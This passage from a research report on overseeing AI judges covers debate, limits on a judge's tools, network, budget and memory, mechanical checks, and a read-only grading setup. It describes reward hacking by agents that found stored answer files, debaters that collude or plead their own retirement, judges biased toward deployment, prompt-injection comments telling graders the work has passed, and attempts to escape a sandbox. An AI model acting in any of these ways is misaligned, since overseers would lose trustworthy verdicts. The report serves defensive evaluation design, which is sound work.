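Later rounds made almost no difference. In the pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the full debate or just the opening statements. This is disappointing for debate, because the theoretical results depend on the debaters narrowing a dispute over several rounds. Later rounds may matter more in a large repository, where one objection won't always lead straight to something the judge can check.

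Debate can also do worse than showing the judge two separate opinions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Two weaker judges averaged 19.6% accuracy without help. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%. The judges reached 57.0% after reading each model's arguments separately, but only 49.2% after a debate in which each model had to defend its original answer.

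When the two models could change their answers and look for the source of their disagreement, the judges scored 62.1%. But the models nearly always agreed in the end, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in all but two of the 607 such cases checked, so the models were then making the decision. Always trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The method also assumes that the models are broadly honest, but a developer may be using the judge to find out whether they are.

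People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests. In that study, each model had to defend its assigned statement for three rounds without conceding. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a test of debate on code, in which people with no programming experience had to decide what a function would return, with help from models such as Claude 3 Opus. The researchers dropped the project mainly because the models couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

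*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit from training models through debate, but one of its judge prompts states that nobody can run code, search or use a calculator. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to agentic work, because its debaters support their arguments with verified quotes from linked sources. Debaters in these experiments never use tools to investigate a repository or computer task and then argue about what they found. The case for using debate to grade such work therefore depends on theory and on experiments with much smaller tasks.

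### Whether the judge stays myopic

If a debate ends in one small question, the judge takes a single step. Step-level and verdict-level myopia are then the same, so a developer can train the judge on that step alone while the debaters still do the search. The judge doesn't choose what to investigate or when to stop, so any preference it has about the outcome has fewer ways to affect the verdict.

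But the whole system is no less goal-directed. It now contains two models trained to make the judge decide in their favour, which is a different goal from being right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* instructs debaters to treat winning, "not absolute honesty", as the primary objective and to use what they know about the judge to their advantage. A coder in a debate might learn to mention that it would be retired if it failed, if that made the judge more lenient. The developer could prevent this by showing the judge only the final question and the evidence for it.

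The design relies on the debaters having opposing goals. They do when each is trying to win, because only one can. Irving and colleagues argue that remembering earlier debates shouldn't change the best strategy, since one side can gain from it only if the other loses. But the design doesn't work for a goal that both debaters share. If both are copies of a model with the goal of keeping other models running, the reviewer might not report a serious flaw. Training would penalise this whenever it made the reviewer lose a debate, but that penalty would end after training. To check for this, a developer could combine planted flaws with the stakes test described earlier.

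Honesty also doesn't rule out other hidden aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and tell the truth while using the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't.

### Evenly matched opponents

Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute, so they suggest using the same model for both sides. Using the same model may not be enough in grading, because the submitting model may have spent hours on a project that the reviewer has only just opened.

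The reviewer's ability to search can matter more than the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time once the reviewer has found a flaw, and passes the work if the reviewer finds none. If the reviewer finds the flaw in half of all flawed submissions, the share of flawed work that passes is

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.95 = 52.5\%$$

If the reviewer finds it 90% of the time, the share falls to 14.5%. Even a perfect judge would only reduce these figures to 50% and 10%. The reviewer therefore needs enough time, tools and access to the submitting model's files for the contest to be fair.

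### Evidence the judge can authenticate

Debate works only if the debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip the judge never sees. Two debaters can argue about whether the coin landed heads or tails, but the judge learns nothing. In the digit experiment, the debaters could reveal only pixels from the real image.

For a code change, the equivalent would be a line from a sealed copy of the repository, or the output of a command that ordinary software reruns for the judge. Text that a debater pastes in and calls a test result doesn't meet this standard. Irving and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that a debater could hack the debate system so that both sides always win.

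Some small questions take a lot of computing to settle. Two debaters might agree that their dispute depends on whether a model reaches a certain score with a different random seed, but checking could take days. The developer would then need a trustworthy record of the original run, made by software that neither debater controlled.

### Persuasion that doesn't beat the truth

Even real evidence can mislead a judge. When the liar won in the digit experiment, it often did so by persuading the judge that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only marked pixels, so the honest agent couldn't point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a line. A debate about code might have the same weakness if debaters could quote existing lines but couldn't show that a necessary check was missing.

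Language gives a dishonest debater more options. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. In response, the researchers saved a copy of the debater at the time of each statement. The opponent could later question that copy, which didn't know how the debate had continued, and show the judge any contradictions.

A developer can test whether truth has the advantage by giving debaters submissions with known flaws and assigning one debater to defend the flawed work. If that debater wins often, better arguments will only make the judge less reliable. The test requires a debater that can argue well for a wrong answer. The models in the NYU project did this so poorly that a judge who saw through them might still have been easy for a better debater to fool.

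## Limiting a judge's tools, permissions and budget

Even when a debate or a rubric narrows the question, some model or program still has to open files and run code, and the developer decides what it may access and do. In the three-part account of agency described earlier, these affordances are separate from a judge's goals, and they are much easier to control. An operating system can stop a judge from deleting a file whatever the judge's goals are, while finding out what those goals are takes difficult testing. However, most limits also prevent the judge from examining some evidence.

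### Read-only access and disposable copies

A judge that can only read can't break a build to make its "fails" verdict true, plant a flaw and then report it, or edit the file that holds the right answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents*, enforce this limit in software. Their judge shares the name VeriCUA with the trained judge described earlier but is a different system. The judge can use only commands from a fixed list, and the software rejects arguments that could run other commands. The software also compares a digital fingerprint of the relevant stored data before and after the checks. On phone tasks, the judge works on a saved snapshot of the device, so researchers can repeat any check on the same state.

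Some evidence appears only if the judge acts. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge joins a simulated world as a character and creates situations that reveal how the graded agent behaves. A read-only judge would have to wait for those situations to arise. If a judge has to change the code in a repository to test it, it can safely use a disposable copy.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, measured what a judge loses without particular tools. Their judge, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded two agents' attempts at 361 desktop tasks:

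| Tools removed | Accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts (%) | Accuracy on UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| Shell and Python | 82.0 | 84.5 |
| Screenshots of earlier steps | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Direct control of the screen | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Shell, Python and screen control | 78.5 | 79.2 |

The labels in this table come from the benchmark's scripts, which wrongly fail some good attempts. With human labels, the full judge's accuracy was about 93% for both agents, so the differences in the table are only approximate. Removing every way for the judge to interact with the machine lowered accuracy by about five points. Most of that drop came from losing screen control, which is also the hardest of these tools to make read-only because a click can change a setting as well as reveal one.

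Banning a judge from changing evidence seems to reduce its accuracy much less than banning interaction. Cui and colleagues also ran the judge several times on the same machine and took a majority vote, both with and without a ban on writing files, deleting files or changing settings. Repetition improved accuracy in both cases, and they conclude that judging these tasks rarely requires changing the important evidence.

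### Working without the network

A judge with no network access can't send hidden tests to anyone, contact the submitting model or download new instructions. It also can't check whether a cited page supports a claim, or whether a newer version of a software library has changed how a function works.

An archive of cited pages and documentation restores much of this evidence and gives every judge the same version of it. But the archive won't contain pages that nobody thought to save. A judge might then treat the gap as evidence, as judges did earlier with the incomplete record of internet standards. The archive tool should report such pages as "not archived" rather than nonexistent.

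Logs can also replace live access to external services. *Claw-Eval* (2026) records the requests that these services received from the graded agent. A judge could check whether an agent sent an email by reading such a record instead of connecting to the mail service. The framework also keeps grading scripts and reference answers out of the agent's workspace until the agent has stopped, so the agent can't copy them.

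### How many steps a judge needs

A cap on steps and computing time stops a judge from searching indefinitely or collecting resources for tiny gains in accuracy. It also prevents slow checks, such as retraining a model, and makes the judge miss anything it would have found only late in its search.

Shi and colleagues varied the cap on turns for DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge on several groups of tasks in *AJ-Bench*. F1 rose as they raised the cap, with most of the gain coming from the first increases. Word and PowerPoint tasks benefited more from extra turns than the others. F1 rewards leniency, so the result doesn't establish that longer searches caught more failures.

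More reasoning effort did not reliably raise the judges' F1 scores. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 overall at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3 without extended thinking and 77.1 with it. The effect varied by task. On broad web searches, GPT-5-mini's score rose with each increase in effort, from 65.9 to 72.8 to 74.5. On Word tasks, it fell from 72.0 at medium effort to 63.6 at high, though there were only 24 attempts to grade.

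Other measurements suggest that how a judge uses its budget can matter more than its size. When Sun and colleagues restricted their judge's exploration, its accuracy on recorded computer tasks fell from 87.2% to 86.4% overall, and from 70.4% to 68.7% on the hard subset. A simpler judge that read each recording in a single call scored 82.2% overall and 57.4% on the hard subset. Running it ten times raised those scores to only 83.5% and 58.5%.

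*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares repeated voting with a method that splits a solution into parts, proposes errors and then checks them. With the same limit on rejecting correct solutions, the structured method caught at least as large a share of wrong ones as voting did at every token budget shown. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) studies checks on artificial websites used to train agents. Better coordination between the checks raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4%, using nearly the same number of tokens as a single model.

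The evidence from code review is more mixed. Trębacz and colleagues varied the budget of OpenAI's reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, its catch rate fell faster on model-written code than on human code. The test also couldn't measure whether more time would reveal bugs that nobody had found. The Claude 5.5 reviewers described earlier accepted far fewer wrong patches at higher effort, so a tight cap may not be worth the tokens it saves when the faults are subtle.

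The best cap also depends on how much evidence the task requires. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested agents on judgements about scientific ideas, such as which papers would be highly cited, with budgets of 15, 30 and 50 messages. The agents tended to gain more from larger budgets on tasks that relied heavily on outside evidence. A developer can find a reasonable cap by having the judge grade submissions of known quality at several budgets and choosing the budget where balanced accuracy levels off.

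Software should enforce the cap, because agents are bad at deciding when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models searching for answers to questions judged five search results useless, then stopped and answered on at most 3% of questions. Agents told their budget mostly kept going until their last permitted action. An enforced stopping rule raised the average success score by 0.03 to 0.06 on questions and by 0.13 to 0.20 on fact-checking. Those agents could fall back on what they remembered from training, but a judge that has failed to find evidence about a new repository can't, so it should return "unresolved".

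A judge can also stop too early, like the ones in *AgentHorizon* that opened only one screenshot. Requiring a minimum amount of work can help. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), the software blocks every request for evidence until the judge has written a plan. A developer could similarly reject a verdict until the judge has cited evidence for each criterion.

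### Erasing memory and fixing the form of the verdict

Erasing a judge's memory after each verdict keeps its notes from affecting later verdicts, but it also prevents the judge from detecting patterns across cases. If a model submits the same fabricated plot in ten repositories, a judge without memory evaluates each one as if it were the first. The developer can keep the logs for people to review and turn recurring problems into new checks. Erasing memory may sacrifice little, since You and colleagues note that in tests of one early agentic judge, memory had limited benefit and there were signs that it could spread errors.

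A fixed format for verdicts leaves less room for persuasion or instructions aimed at whoever reads the result. It also excludes any fault that doesn't fit the form, so the form needs a place for unexpected problems and an option to abstain. Sun and colleagues let the judge return findings on each requirement, and every finding must cite a check that the software ran. Code then turns the findings into a pass, a fail or an abstention. On phone tasks, the judge decided 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those. On scientific software, it decided 70% and was right in 91.6% of those.

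The order of the fields can affect accuracy too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated the quality of 54 codebases from 1 to 5. Making it write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the codebases, so these figures mostly measure agreement with another model.

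Software that mishandles a judge's output can also hide the fact that the judge is broken. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without scores, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing score. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. When a judge gives no usable verdict, the software should record the verdict as missing.

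### Instructions hidden in the work

The work being judged can contain text written to control the judge, an attack called prompt injection. For example, an attacker might use a comment in a repository to tell automated graders that the results have already passed and need no further checks. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on the security of AI judges and related topics and reviewed 45 in detail. They found significant weaknesses, and describe judges both as targets of manipulation and as tools for attacking other systems.

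The risk grows with how much a judge reads. If one of a repository's 500 files contains the comment, a direct judge that receives ten files at random has a 2% chance of seeing it, while an agentic judge that opens 100 at random has a 20% chance. A submitter can raise those chances by putting the comment in the README or in an error message that appears when the judge runs the program.

The damage then depends on what the judge can do. If it can only return a verdict, the attack can cause a wrong verdict. With network access, the judge might also leak the hidden tests; with write access, it might delete evidence; and with lasting memory, it might carry the instruction into later cases. You et al. add that in a system of several judges, one can pass harmful instructions to another.

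The judge's prompt in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* includes a warning that recorded text may try to manipulate an AI agent. Such a warning is worth including, but the judge may ignore it. Blocking network access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the judge's compliance. Neither measure guarantees a correct verdict. The developer can measure the remaining risk by planting manipulative instructions in submissions of known quality and counting how many verdicts change.

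### Letting mechanical checks overrule the judge

Wahi argues that an AI judge should advise, and that deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules, should have the final say. The argument comes from months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts, mostly for reviewing legal documents. One model proposes a change, and another, called the Teacher, judges it. The system applies a change $p$ to the current prompt $S$ only if

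$$M(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(p) = 1$$

where $M$ is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check and $T$ is 1 if the Teacher approves. The system then measures the pass rate $R$ on a set of cases and keeps the change only if $R(S \text{ with } p) \ge R(S)$. The Teacher can block a change, but it can't rescue one that a mechanical check has rejected.

Over about 50 rounds, these controls rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed the mechanical checks and received the Teacher's approval but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another three added instructions for the target model to read files or run commands, two added too many examples, and one was the placeholder rubric. The remaining change had passed a "canary", a case that no honest answer can pass, which meant that an agent had found the stored answers.

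The same problem had inflated earlier scores. Agents with access to their workspace found saved answer files and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, but the same setup scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. Limiting the submitting model can therefore matter as much as limiting the judge.

The six reversals are good evidence that a model's approval of a change after reading it can't replace measuring the change's effect. They are weaker evidence that mechanical checks should have final authority in general. On the contract cases, another AI judge decides whether each answer meets the written requirement, so the final measurement still depends on a model's judgement. Fixed rules can also enforce a mistake consistently. In one case, a data-loading error marked contracts without required tax clauses as compliant, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt. Wahi's evidence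 also comes from one model family, single runs and sets that mostly have fewer than 20 cases.

A judge can help find such mistakes. *OpenComputer* compares an AI evaluator's verdicts with those of its hard-coded checks and investigates the disagreements. The system may then repair the checks, but it can't alter the recorded run, the task or the expected outcome. But if it wrongly accepts the evaluator's verdict, the repaired check will repeat the evaluator's mistake. For grading code, it makes sense to let a failed mechanical check block a pass, let the judge dispute the check, and have a person settle the dispute.

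### What limits can't change

The main objection to limiting a judge's tools, permissions and budget is that this restricts how the judge can pursue a goal but doesn't stop it from having one. A judge with the goal of getting the submitting model deployed can pass bad work from inside any sandbox, because returning a verdict is the one action every judge must be able to take.

A single pass-or-fail verdict has little influence, but a developer may train a model on 100,000 of them. Suppose the judge is normally wrong 10% of the time, and a bias towards one kind of work raises this to 11%. That adds 1,000 wrong verdicts, all pushing the model towards that kind of work. An auditor who rechecks 200 verdicts would expect 22 errors instead of 20, but chance alone typically moves the count by about four. The auditor would need to recheck roughly 7,000 verdicts to have a good chance of noticing the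 bias.

Limits still help with a judge that has such a goal. They can hide the stakes, which the judges in the peer-preservation experiments knew. They also make stakes tests more informative. If a judge can only output a verdict, comparing its verdicts under different stakes covers almost everything it could do to influence the outcome. A judge with wider permissions could give the same verdict every time and still help the submitting model in a way the test doesn't measure.

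### A read-only setup for grading a repository

The table sketches one setup for grading a replicated research paper. The numbers are starting points that a developer would adjust after testing.

| Permission | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Sealed copy that the judge can read and search but not change | The judge can't create the fault it reports |
| Running code | Up to 20 runs, each in a new copy that the software then deletes | The judge can test changes without affecting the original |
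| Full rerun | Ordinary software does it once before grading and saves the log | The judge gets the most expensive evidence without controlling how it is made |
| User account | No passwords, administrator rights or access to other projects | Hidden instructions can't make the judge use powers it lacks |
| Network | None, with an archive of the paper, its citations and software manuals | Nothing leaves, but the judge can still check most references |
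| Context | The paper and rubric, without the submitter's name or what depends on the verdict | The judge has less reason to favour an outcome |
| Budget | 60 actions and two hours, with at least one piece of evidence per criterion | The judge can neither search forever nor skip the search |
| Memory | Kept during grading, then erased, with a log for people | Notes and hidden instructions can't reach the next case |
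| Verdict | For each criterion, the evidence, then the reason, then "met", "not met" or "unresolved", plus one field for other faults | Code can combine the answers and people can check them |
| Final decision | A failed mechanical check or an unresolved criterion prevents an automatic pass | The judge can't approve work by persuasion alone |

"Read-only" here applies to the original submission, since running code nearly always writes something. *AgentProofBench* (2026) similarly runs the programs that verify web agents' work with a read-only filesystem, a small temporary workspace and an account without special privileges.

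The submitted code also needs limits, because it may interfere with the grading. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a sandbox that prevents submitted functions from creating files, starting other programs or opening network connections. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried to read the answer files, escape the sandbox and forge success messages, and the controls had to stop every attempt. A developer could run the same attacks on this setup, then grade submissions of known quality with and without each limit to see which limits reduce accuracy.
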